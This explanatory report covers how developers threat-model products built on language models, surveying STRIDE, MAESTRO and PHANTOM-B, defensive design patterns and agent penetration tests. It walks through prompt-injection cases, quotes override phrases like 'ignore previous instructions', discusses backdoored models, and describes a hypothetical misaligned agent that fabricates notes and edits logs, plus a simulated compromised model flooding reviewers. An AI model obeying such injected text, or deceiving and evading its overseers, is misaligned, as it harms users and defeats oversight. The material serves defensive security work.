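# How application developers build threat models of the language models they integrate

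## What is a threat model, and what does a language model change?

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who or what could harm it, how, and what its builders do about it. Software companies have written them since at least the 1990s, mostly for programs that do the same thing every time and whose source code an engineer can read. Many products now contain a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Application developers, the people who build these products, usually get the model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and often connect it to email, files or a command line. A model with that kind of access can act as well as write, and is called an agent. Its developer has to plan for a component that somebody else built and that sometimes follows instructions from strangers.

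### How threat modelling works

Most methods answer some or all of four questions, which OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* lists: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free security guidance.)

Suppose a small firm builds recruiting software that lets applicants upload their CVs, lets recruiters search them, and sends out interview invitations. The software does not contain a language model yet. The team starts its threat model with the assets, the things worth protecting. Some are obvious, such as the applicants' personal details and the mail server password. Others are less tangible, such as customer trust, which Microsoft's guide for software teams, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, counts as an asset.

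Somebody then draws the system, usually as a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) notes that every style of this diagram has the same four kinds of item: external entities (here the applicants and recruiters), processes (the program that handles uploads), data stores (the CV database) and data flows (the arrows between them). Dashed red lines often mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the team trusts to different degrees. A CV crosses a trust boundary on its way from the public internet into the firm's network, and the program on the inner side should check the file before doing anything else with it.

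Once the team has a diagram, it looks for attacks. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product groups with this work, wrote in 2007 that the company used to ask engineers to brainstorm, and that the exercise went much better with some structure. That structure was STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that originated in *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999). The team considers whether each of the six could happen at each item in the diagram. The examples in the table are Shostack's.

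| Threat | What it is | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Integrity | Altering a packet as it crosses the local network |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people with no right to see it | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers on a website |
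| Denial of service | Stopping or degrading a service | Availability | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | A limited user becoming an administrator |

Microsoft warns that the checklist is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, much of which involves questioning one's own assumptions. Examples in its guide include the assumptions that open-source components contain no malicious code and that everyone who logs in means well. The team should ask what happens if these are false. Software built on a language model adds the assumption that the model will do what the developer asked, which can be false for several unrelated reasons.

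### What the language model breaks

Suppose the firm now adds a language model that reads each CV and scores it against the job description. This creates a problem similar to one web developers already know, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

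Language models have no equivalent fix, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database treats instructions and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the same weakness in the architecture, where the same layers process a single sequence of tokens drawn from sources that deserve different levels of trust.

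The firm can still draw a dashed red line between its instructions and the CV, but nothing inside the model enforces it. Makers train their models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and developers can label the CV as data with special markers. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but sees them as an overlay on a technology that doesn't itself distinguish instructions from data.

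The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once doesn't show that the model will pass it every time. Microsoft's advice on threat modelling for AI systems is that teams running products at very large scale should stop ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood. They should set priorities by impact and use likelihood only to shape the response. In a product with three billion interactions a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions would occur about three thousand times a day. The argument is weaker for a small firm that handles 200 CVs a day, where a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once in fourteen years. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance, and can keep rewording a CV until some version works.

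The developer usually can't settle this by inspecting the model either. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer who rents a model over the internet never receives the weights, and one who downloads them can't work out what the model will do with a given CV by reading them, as a reviewer might with source code.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out that the existing methods were built for deterministic software. They also found no agreed benchmark for judging threat models of any kind, so it is hard to say whether an adapted method works better than the old one.

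The older threats also remain. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, and they count the user interface, the databases and the other software around a model as part of the system to protect. They cite a leak of ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and payment details caused by problems with open-source components, a kind of failure that STRIDE covers well.

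### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it into the application, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material that the model will read later, such as a webpage or an email, and needs no access to the model. David C's example is a CV with hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a related term, jailbreaking, for getting a model to violate its safety policies. The two terms overlap because an injected instruction can have that goal.

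An indirect attack succeeds only if four conditions hold. The attacker must control some outside data, and the instruction in it must survive whatever the application does to the text before the model reads it. The text must also have a path to something that matters, such as a tool that sends email, as *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) sets out. Finally, the model must comply. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* therefore distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. A detector that flags suspicious text does not show whether that text controls the model's response.

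Models comply with prompt-injection attacks much less often than they used to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. The higher failure rate on indirect attacks matters to anyone building an agent, because those attacks arrive through email and files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model.

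These results are good for a product but poor for a security boundary. A parameterised query doesn't fail 2% of the time, and an attacker who can send 15 emails can send 1,500. Even where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be around 2%, if the scenarios are treated as independent trials. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

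David C suggests a different comparison, with a much older bug. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

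Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user but could not keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to a specific file, so that the user's request could use only the user's authority.

The recruiting agent is in the compiler's position. It has the firm's access to the mail server and the database, and an applicant supplies some of the text that determines how it uses that access. Hardy could repair the compiler, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so a developer can only limit the damage. The developer therefore has to plan for a worst case in which an attacker can do anything with the model's tools that direct access to them would allow.

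David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's CV would then be unable to read other people's CVs or send invitations. It could still return a score, and the rule would not stop hidden text in the CV from inflating it. The rule also makes agents less convenient, since much of their appeal is that they can read something and then act on it.

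### Four reasons a model may do harm

Prompt injection is only one way the recruiting agent could go wrong. A *steered* model does harm because an outsider's text has redirected it, as when the hidden line in the CV gets its author an interview. A *mistaken* model does harm without any attacker, by making an error or going further than it was asked to. For example, a recruiter asks the agent to remove duplicate applications, and it deletes the application of one of two different people called Maria Silva.

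A *tampered* model is one whose weights or training data somebody deliberately altered before the developer received it. For example, a model the firm downloaded from a public site might give top marks to any CV containing a certain odd phrase. Security researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor. A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Suppose training left the agent pursuing high ratings from recruiters instead of good shortlists. It might then invent notes on CVs it never opened and edit the log to hide this.

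Only the misaligned model is an adversary with aims of its own. The adversary is the applicant in the case of the steered model, and whoever altered the file in the case of the tampered model. The mistaken model involves no adversary. Tampering and misalignment can overlap, since a tamperer could build in lasting hostile aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives "deliberately engineered misalignment" a separate heading from misalignment that might arise by accident in training.

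The four can look identical in a log file, since each can appear as the same deleted record. Some defences work against all of them. An agent without permission to delete anything can't delete Maria Silva's application for any reason. Other defences work against only some. A filter that screens incoming CVs for hidden instructions won't prevent a mistake. Asking the model to double-check its work may catch a mistake, but a misaligned model could deliberately approve its own harmful work. AI control, a field of research on using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, starts from that possibility.

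Threat modelling could accommodate most of this from the start. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, so a model's harmful mistakes count. They also described the rogue administrator, who turns nearly unlimited powers against the system, and "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, intentionally or not. A misaligned agent with broad access looks more like these two than anything in the six STRIDE categories. Kohnfelder and Garg listed both among the threats that software alone could not fully address, and they thought very little could be done about the rogue administrator.

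### Who can see and change what

Three parties share responsibility for the recruiting agent: the maker that trained the model, the application developer who built the product, and the user, here a recruiter. The table gives the usual division when the maker runs the model on its own computers.

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The weights, the training data, its own test results | The training, the built-in safeguards, which model answers a request |
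| Application developer | The instructions and data going in, the text and tool requests coming out | The instructions, the tools and permissions, the checks around the model, the choice of supplier |
| User | Their own messages and the replies, seldom the developer's instructions | What they type, upload and approve |

The applicant is none of the three but can still add text to the model's input. Natanzi and Tang list this outside author as a separate kind of attacker from the user who types prompts and the supply-chain attacker who tampers with the model's files.

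The model's maker controls more of an application's behaviour than it may appear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A developer chooses between them, but Anthropic decides what the safeguards block. Some requests may also be answered by a different model from the one the developer chose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5, it recorded the system falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. A firm that had tested its recruiting agent on one model could therefore have some of the agent's work done by another.

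The developer depends almost entirely on the model's maker for assurances about misalignment. Anthropic argues in its August report that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely in the models covered, and that misalignment is less likely to lead to catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. Both claims may well be right, but the recruiting firm cannot check them. The second claim also concerns only catastrophes, and the loss of the firm's CV database would be far too small to count as one.

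The firm does control what the model's output can affect. It can hold each invitation until a recruiter approves it, or give the agent a read-only copy of the database. If it runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it then has to find out who else has handled the file.

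## How is a threat model drawn up for such an application?

An online shop wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the assistant finds the order, returns the money and sends a reply. The shop rents its model, so, like the recruiting firm, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The application's team can draw up a threat model in five steps. It diagrams the data flows, marks every source of text the model reads, lists every action the model can take, works out what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wrote, and chooses limits to enforce outside the model.

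### From the diagram to the worst case

In 2023 the AI Village, a community of security researchers, published a template that still works, GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*. Its diagram has the model in the middle and three trust boundaries around it. In the shop's version, the mailbox, the payment company's refund function and the order database each sit across a different boundary. Data crosses the mailbox boundary in both directions. Developers already distrusted what users type in, but a stranger's email can also shape the model's output, so the shop has to check the output as carefully as the input.

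GTKlondike also wrote down the assumptions behind the diagram. The shop's list should include the assumption that the "From" line of an email identifies the customer. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so this assumption is false, and a team that never wrote it down might have relied on it to check refund requests.

Besides the email, the model may read attachments, older messages quoted underneath, a courier's delivery notes and the name on the customer's account. Strangers can write in the name field, so even a name can contain instructions to the model. *Building secure AI agents*, a guide from the web hosting company Vercel, includes a joke about a parent who gave a child a name that begins "Ignore all previous instructions" and continues with an order to email out the dataset.

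Next to each source, the team should record who can write to it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture retailer's support chatbot and rates the risk from its internal help articles as low, because only employees write them and the company could presumably identify anyone who planted an injection. This low rating holds only if the chatbot's search excludes product reviews, which customers can write.

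The list of actions starts with the three tools the team gave the assistant, which look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. It should also cover whatever other software does with the model's output. If staff view draft replies in a browser, a draft can contain an image whose web address includes customer data, and the browser sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image. Vercel describes a similar exploit against GitLab Duo, a coding assistant, after it had read a file containing planted text.

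Two tools that are harmless separately can also do damage together. The security company Snyk built a demonstration agent that could fetch the logs of a failed software build and post comments on a public page. In *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), an outsider writes a note asking the agent to copy any keys and tokens from the logs into its comment, supposedly for debugging, and the agent does so. Both tools worked as designed, and the agent had permission to use them. In the shop's case, an email could get the assistant to look up a different customer's order and send back the home address.

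For the fourth step, Vercel advises developers to remove any capability if they couldn't accept the worst an attacker could do with it. With an unrestricted refund tool, an attacker can choose any order, any amount and perhaps any bank account. Developers can remove most of this risk by having ordinary code set those details before the model gets the tool. Vercel's own example is an analytics tool that lets the model choose which client's data to retrieve, and the safer version fixes the client in advance.

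The shop could likewise make customers sign in, then give the assistant a refund tool that works only on that customer's orders, sends money only to the original card and never pays more than the recorded price. The remaining attack is for a customer to talk the assistant into refunding a sofa that arrived in perfect condition.

### What a refund ceiling is worth

Suppose each hostile email succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, which lies between the failure rates that OpenAI reported for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

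1 − (1 − p)^n

which comes to 39% for 100 emails and 99.3% for 1,000.

Of 1,000 hostile emails, about 5 succeed. If the assistant can refund up to $5,000 at a time, those emails could cost the company up to $25,000. A $50 limit reduces that to $250. To achieve the same reduction, a better filter would have to cut the success rate a hundredfold, to one email in 20,000. According to Snyk, developers have to reduce the impact of an attack because nobody can reduce its likelihood to zero.

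If the attempts are not independent, though, the losses on a single day can be much larger. An average success rate of 0.5% still gives an expected 5 successes in 1,000 attempts, but the spread around that number can be very different. Suppose a fault makes the model obey every hostile email on one day in 200 and none on the other days. The average is still 0.5%, but if 1,000 emails arrive on the bad day, all of them succeed, and with a $50 ceiling on each refund, the shop loses $50,000. So the shop also needs a limit on the day's total, say $1,000, after which a person must approve refunds.

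Attackers also choose their wording, so the average rate may not be the one that matters. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested six styles of injected command on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Without any defence, the model complied in 20 of 144 trials (14%). But one style, which claimed that the document's owner required the action, worked half the time, so p is 50% for an attacker who has found that wording.

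Repeated attempts in those trials were close to independent. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that ten tries with the best style would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, or 93.6% if the attacker resends one identical prompt. The formula is a decent approximation there, provided the developer uses the attacker's best success rate.

### The same assistant with no attacker

Refunds can also go wrong without an attacker. A customer asks for "49,90" back, using the decimal comma common in much of Europe, and the assistant tries to refund $4,990. Another customer praises a new sofa and asks for a refund on a kettle, and the assistant refunds the price of the sofa. Tying refunds to the recorded price stops the first mistake but not the second.

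A filter for hostile text doesn't prevent these mistakes, but the ceiling still limits the loss from them. If the assistant gets 5 out of every 1,000 honest emails wrong, it can pay out at most $25,000 in error under the high ceiling and $250 under the low one. The real loss would probably be smaller, since mistaken payments, unlike an attacker's requests, are usually below the maximum.

Aljumaily and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they ran their tasks without any attack. With no defence, the small Qwen model still took an unauthorised action in 40% of runs. Defences aimed at injected text lowered that figure only to between 31% and 37%. A program outside the model that checked every action against the task lowered it to zero. The share of tasks completed also rose from 50% to 71%, because the checks stopped the model from damaging its own work. A larger model from the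 same family, Qwen2.5-7B, made no such errors on these tasks with or without the checks.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes a similar case in which an agent books the cheapest flights for employees. The agent may pick the wrong San Jose, or choose a flight next year because it costs less. Bishop Fox recommends setting fixed limits, such as a maximum of $250 per flight, and using an employee number where a name could be ambiguous.

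A ceiling on refunds doesn't help a customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refuses. The customer loses money even though the shop doesn't, so the team has to enter that harm separately in the threat model, perhaps with a route to a human as the remedy. Lies are another gap, because they can mislead the assistant without injecting any instruction. A customer might falsely report a broken kettle, and in Bishop Fox's example a flight vendor moves part of its price into fees so that its ticket looks cheapest.

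### What STRIDE, MAESTRO and the other methods add

The shop's team could do all of this without a named method. A method mainly helps the team consider questions it would otherwise have skipped, and these questions differ quite a bit between methods.

STRIDE's six categories still apply to every item in the diagram. For the shop, they cover forged senders, altered order records and disputes over who authorised a refund. Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient when an AI component only fetches data from an internal database, since ordinary software in the same place would face much the same threats. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* extends STRIDE by having the team look for adversarial and conversational threats as well as conventional ones such as eavesdropping.

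In a 2023 threat model, GTKlondike applied STRIDE to each of the three trust boundaries, listed strengths and weaknesses in separate columns, and arrived at seven vulnerabilities. Its omissions now look dated. GTKlondike treated made-up answers as a known limitation to plan around, and left out poisoned training data for lack of a recent case outside academic research. The list therefore mostly covers models that are steered, and has little on models that are mistaken or have been tampered with.

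Adam Shostack, who described how Microsoft came to use STRIDE, has since written a counterpart for language models. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight kinds of problem to check for with each model in the diagram: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Some of these raise new questions for the shop. One is whether it could explain to an angry customer why the assistant refused a refund. Asking the assistant won't settle this, because it will produce a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with what happened. Another is whether the assistant treats some groups of customers more generously than others.

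PHANTOM-B's anthropomorphization prompt warns developers not to expect a model to have intentions or feel guilt. This is sensible advice for a team that thinks a stern instruction will restrain the assistant. But it leaves developers no obvious place to record model misalignment as a threat, because under the nearest heading, talk of a model's intentions counts as a mistake.

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) is much larger. Ken Huang published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover poisoned data, attacks on the model itself, unpredictable autonomous behaviour and agents that interact with each other.

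The developer divides the system into seven layers and goes through a list of threats for each. Here is roughly what that would mean for the shop:

- **Foundation model:** does the rented model contain a hidden trigger?
- **Data operations:** who could plant text in the order notes or help articles?
- **Agent framework:** could one of the software libraries that connect the model to its tools be malicious?
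- **Deployment and infrastructure:** who could steal the key to the payment account?
- **Evaluation and observability:** could someone alter the logs so that odd refunds don't show?
- **Security and compliance:** this layer cuts across the others, and covers among other things any AI the shop uses to guard the assistant.
- **Agent ecosystem:** could another agent impersonate a customer, or manipulate the assistant's goal?

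The team then looks for threats that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and impact, plans its defences, and keeps monitoring the application after launch. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the server that runs an agent and plants bad data in its database, which corrupts the next version of the model. A team that applies STRIDE to one data flow at a time could easily miss that chain. Threat models can also be very specific. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) ties threats to individual files in an open-source agent.

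MAESTRO takes time. Shostack rates it as very hard to learn, partly because it doesn't follow the four questions that most methods share. He has a rival method to promote and says he did not evaluate how much detail MAESTRO provides, but the complaint is plausible. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, themselves observe that companies are putting agents into production without threat models, and a small company that has no threat model is unlikely to start with seven layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains.

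The layers also overlap. Bishop Fox puts an agent with too many permissions under security and compliance in one example and under infrastructure in another, and notes that the second case would be tampering under STRIDE. Shostack avoids this problem by describing the items in PHANTOM-B as prompts rather than categories, so nobody has to decide where a threat belongs.

| Method | What the developer asks | What gets little attention |
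|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, adapted | Which of the six threats could occur at each item and arrow, including through conversation with the model? | Honest mistakes, unless the team adds them |
| AI Village model | What could cross each of the three boundaries around the model, in either direction? | Made-up answers, poisoned training data |
| PHANTOM-B | Which of eight known problems does this use of a model have? | Defences, and a model with aims of its own |
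| MAESTRO | What could go wrong in each layer, and how could it spread to the others? | Misalignment that no attacker caused |

MAESTRO is the only one of the four with an explicit entry for goals. Huang lists "goal misalignment" among the gaps in older methods, but the example is a stock-trading agent that somebody has corrupted to maximise losses, and a later entry on misalignment spreading between agents gives poisoned data as a cause. In this report's terms, those are mostly tampered or steered models. The second version describes compromised agents as insider threats with legitimate credentials, which again implies an attacker. Snyk goes further by citing Anthropic's experiments in which models chose harmful actions without any adversarial prompt, though the worked examples in its guide all involve injection or careless design.

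### Limits outside the model, and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. A refund assistant can't follow this literally, since its purpose is to issue refunds in response to emails. It also combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to change something, which an agent must not have all at once under Meta's "Rule of Two", as Snyk describes it. The shop can only limit the actions an email can trigger to those that ordinary code would also approve.

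**Scoped tools** are the easiest way to do that. *AI Agents Security*, a developer's blog post, argues that an agent should have exactly the rights of the customer it serves. Its shopping agent can see only that customer's orders and add items to the basket, which is still useful, and a customer who tricks it gains nothing new. The argument is convincing for shopping but doesn't apply to refunds, because customers have no right to refund themselves. An assistant with only the customer's rights could only file a refund request. To save its staff any work on refunds, the shop has to give the assistant some of its own authority.

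**Separating untrusted text from actions** takes more work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, all of which give up some flexibility.

The strictest is the action selector, where the model turns a request into one item from a fixed menu and never receives the result. The shop's menu might contain "send order status" and "open a return form". Text in the order database therefore can't affect the model, but the assistant can't handle requests outside the menu or adapt its reply to the result.

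In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of steps before it reads any outside data. If an employee tells an assistant to send today's calendar to the boss, text hidden in a calendar entry can alter the body of that email but can't add another email. A related pattern, code-then-execute, replaces the list with a short program. Both depend on the instruction coming from someone trustworthy. In the shop it comes from a customer, so the developer would have to write one plan and use it for every email.

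The dual-model pattern suits the shop better. One model reads the email but has no tools, while another has the tools but never sees the email. Ordinary software passes only strictly formatted values between them. (A simpler variant, map-reduce, runs a separate tool-less model on each document and combines the answers, so that one bad document can't affect how the system treats the others.) The reading model could fill in a form with an order number, a reason from a list of six, and a choice between refund and replacement. The worst an injected instruction can then do is make the model fill in the form falsely, which the customer could have done anyway. The drawback is that customers whose problem doesn't fit the form have to wait for a human, such as someone who has been given the same kettle by a relative and asks to keep the one they bought at half price.

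The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a buyer who asks for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. Deleting the message removes that instruction, but it also removes everything else the buyer wrote, including anything the reply should have acknowledged.

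Few measurements of these tradeoffs are available. Aljumaily and colleagues cite one for CaMeL, a code-then-execute system, which solved 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Losing 7 percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a security guarantee, but at that rate, staff at a shop that receives 1,000 emails a day would have to handle 70 more of them themselves.

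**Approval by a person** is the obvious safeguard for refunds above the ceiling, but it takes staff time, and reviewers make more mistakes as they get tired. By the formula from earlier, a reviewer who misses one bad request in ten will approve at least one of 20 independent bad requests with probability 88%. The shop can cap how many requests from any one customer's case go to the reviewer and refuse the rest automatically.

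**Isolation** means running the agent where it can reach only a few files and network addresses. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends it for coding agents, which run command-line tools with all the user's permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think isolation doesn't reduce the usefulness of a database agent that writes its own analysis code, but greatly reduces that of a coding agent that can consult only approved documentation. Isolation would do little to protect the shop, because its assistant does damage through the refund tool, which has to stay connected.

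### A test with a fully compromised model

Aljumaily and colleagues compared many of these limits in a single experiment published in November 2026. It had 13 office and industrial tasks and 12 tools, including email, file editing, a command line and a control for machine settings. A separate program evaluated each run by what had actually changed.

Their most powerful attacker is a fully compromised model, which obeys the attacker with probability 1 and tries every variant of every attack in the library, including flooding the human reviewer with requests. They assume that the program that checks each action, its rules, the tools and the approval channel all remain trustworthy. The definition doesn't depend on why the model is compromised, so a limit that holds against this attacker should also hold for a model with aims of its own, as far as the limit covers the harm in question.

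They simulated this attacker. Separately, they tested two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a fixed set of injected texts, with 156 attacks for each model and defence. The table gives the share of runs in which an attack succeeded. The harm score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on the most dangerous tool the attacker used.

| Defence | Compromised model (simulated) | Mean harm (simulated) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
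|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 100% | 10.00 | 65% | 55% |
| Marking outside text, plus a model that detects attacks | 100% | 10.00 | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 7.08 | 42% | 67% |
| Strict checks on the details of each action | 62% | 2.92 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the current task only | 23% | 0.69 | 1% | 8% |

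The last defence combines a stronger form of the scoped tool with a rule about where confidential data may go. With this defence, the compromised model never carried out a severe action (one rated 8 or higher). The real models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the checks stopped nearly all of these proposals.

The details of the checking code mattered a great deal. A simple check on each action's details would have let through 18 of 33 working attack variants, a careful check 6, and the task-bound permissions 1. Some variants used familiar tricks, such as adding the attacker's address to a list of legitimate recipients. A team that writes "refunds only to the customer's own card" into its threat model still has to write code to enforce that rule, and the code can miss attacks.

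Human review worked poorly by itself. In the simulation, a compromised model that could request approval without limit got a severe action approved every time. Allowing only one request per run cut that to 17%, and allowing two cut it to 37%. Review worked much better when added to the task-bound permissions, where it reduced mean harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but only when the system sent even minor actions to a person after the model had read outside text. The shop's assistant reads outside text in every case, so under that arrangement a person would have to review every refund.

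The poor results for the detector are less reliable. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in the simulation that detectors become less effective under repeated attack, but their data from the larger model contradict this, since none of 156 attacks got past marking and detection together. However, nobody in that test adapted the attacks to the detector, and the paper cites work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. Both Qwen models are far weaker than what a shop would rent today, so the percentages measured on them are a poor guide to current products.

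The good result for task-bound permissions was partly built into the test, as the paper acknowledges, because the checking program had the same list of authorised actions as the judging program. A real shop has no such list and has to work out from its refund policy and order records what each email entitles the customer to.

All 14 attacks that got past those permissions on the real models were on the same task. The model had permission to write a status report on equipment pressure, and the injected text contained an instruction to write something false. The harm scale rates the tool used, not the content, so a false report scores 3 out of 10. That may be fair for a shop, where the nearest equivalent is a $50 refund on a working kettle, but the lead author works for an oil company, where a false pressure reading could do much more harm than that score suggests.

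## What do developers assume about the models they use?

Few open-source projects, with or without a language model, seem to be as methodical as the online shop's team, which drew a diagram, listed every source of text and wrote down its assumptions. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers about how they find threats and deal with them. Almost all of them did so without an established method. Much open-source work is voluntary and decentralised, security expertise is scarce, and the developers expected a structured method to be burdensome and bring little benefit.

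Many products probably have no document that records what their developers assume about the model. Researchers have to ask the developers, or infer their assumptions from what they build and complain about. It matters a lot whom they ask, because an application developer has to decide in advance what will happen when a stranger's email reaches the model, while a programmer who uses a coding assistant, such as Claude Code, can usually check the result before relying on it. That programmer may also be writing software that contains no model. Most of the detailed interviews are with people who use coding assistants.

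### Developers who build on models

The closest study of an application team covers a single firm, whose product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, partly using rented OpenAI models. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three AI-specific threat-modelling methods to this product and gave the results to seven members of the development team. They rated statements such as "The method surfaced threats we would likely have missed otherwise" on a six-point scale and answered two open questions.

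One of the team's developers wrote that "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener", and said of data leaking through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team's product takes in email from outside the company, so it faces prompt injection in much the same way as the shop does. At least one of its developers had apparently not considered that an email could contain instructions the model would follow.

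The methods would not have corrected every such assumption. The STRIDE-based method didn't flag prompt injection, and none of the three flagged excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The team rated one method, which treats the model itself as a main target for attackers, as less effective than the other two. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this was because the firm rents its models and doesn't train any. If so, the team may have regarded tampering as the supplier's concern.

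The study questioned only seven people at one firm, and they judged the methods from a written summary without applying them. Several of the paper's authors also work in industry, at CREATUM. But the participants do build on a model.

Penetration tests, in which hired or in-house testers attack a system with permission, provide different evidence because the testers can compare what a team assumed with what happened. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. Afterwards, the researchers asked the development teams what protections had been in place.

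The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads the report and its comments, looks through the code and proposes a fix. The team told the testers that users who apply the tag "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But anyone who can file a bug report can hide instructions in it, for example inside a link with no visible text. The assistant reads the instructions in the raw text, but the owner sees only blank space and so has consented to something they could not see.

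This team also assumed that a list of approved commands would restrict the assistant, but the list included two standard utilities, `sed` and `find`, that can launch other commands. It assumed that its cloud servers were secure enough because they had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. The monitoring on those servers looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it raised no alarm about the assistant's commands, which came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues use the term "controllable insider threat" for an agent in this position, with the steered model as the insider.

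The second product was a platform on which customers could design their own chat agents. Its developers enforced few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote it and ran it, so relying on the model's judgement as a safeguard would not have kept an attacker out.

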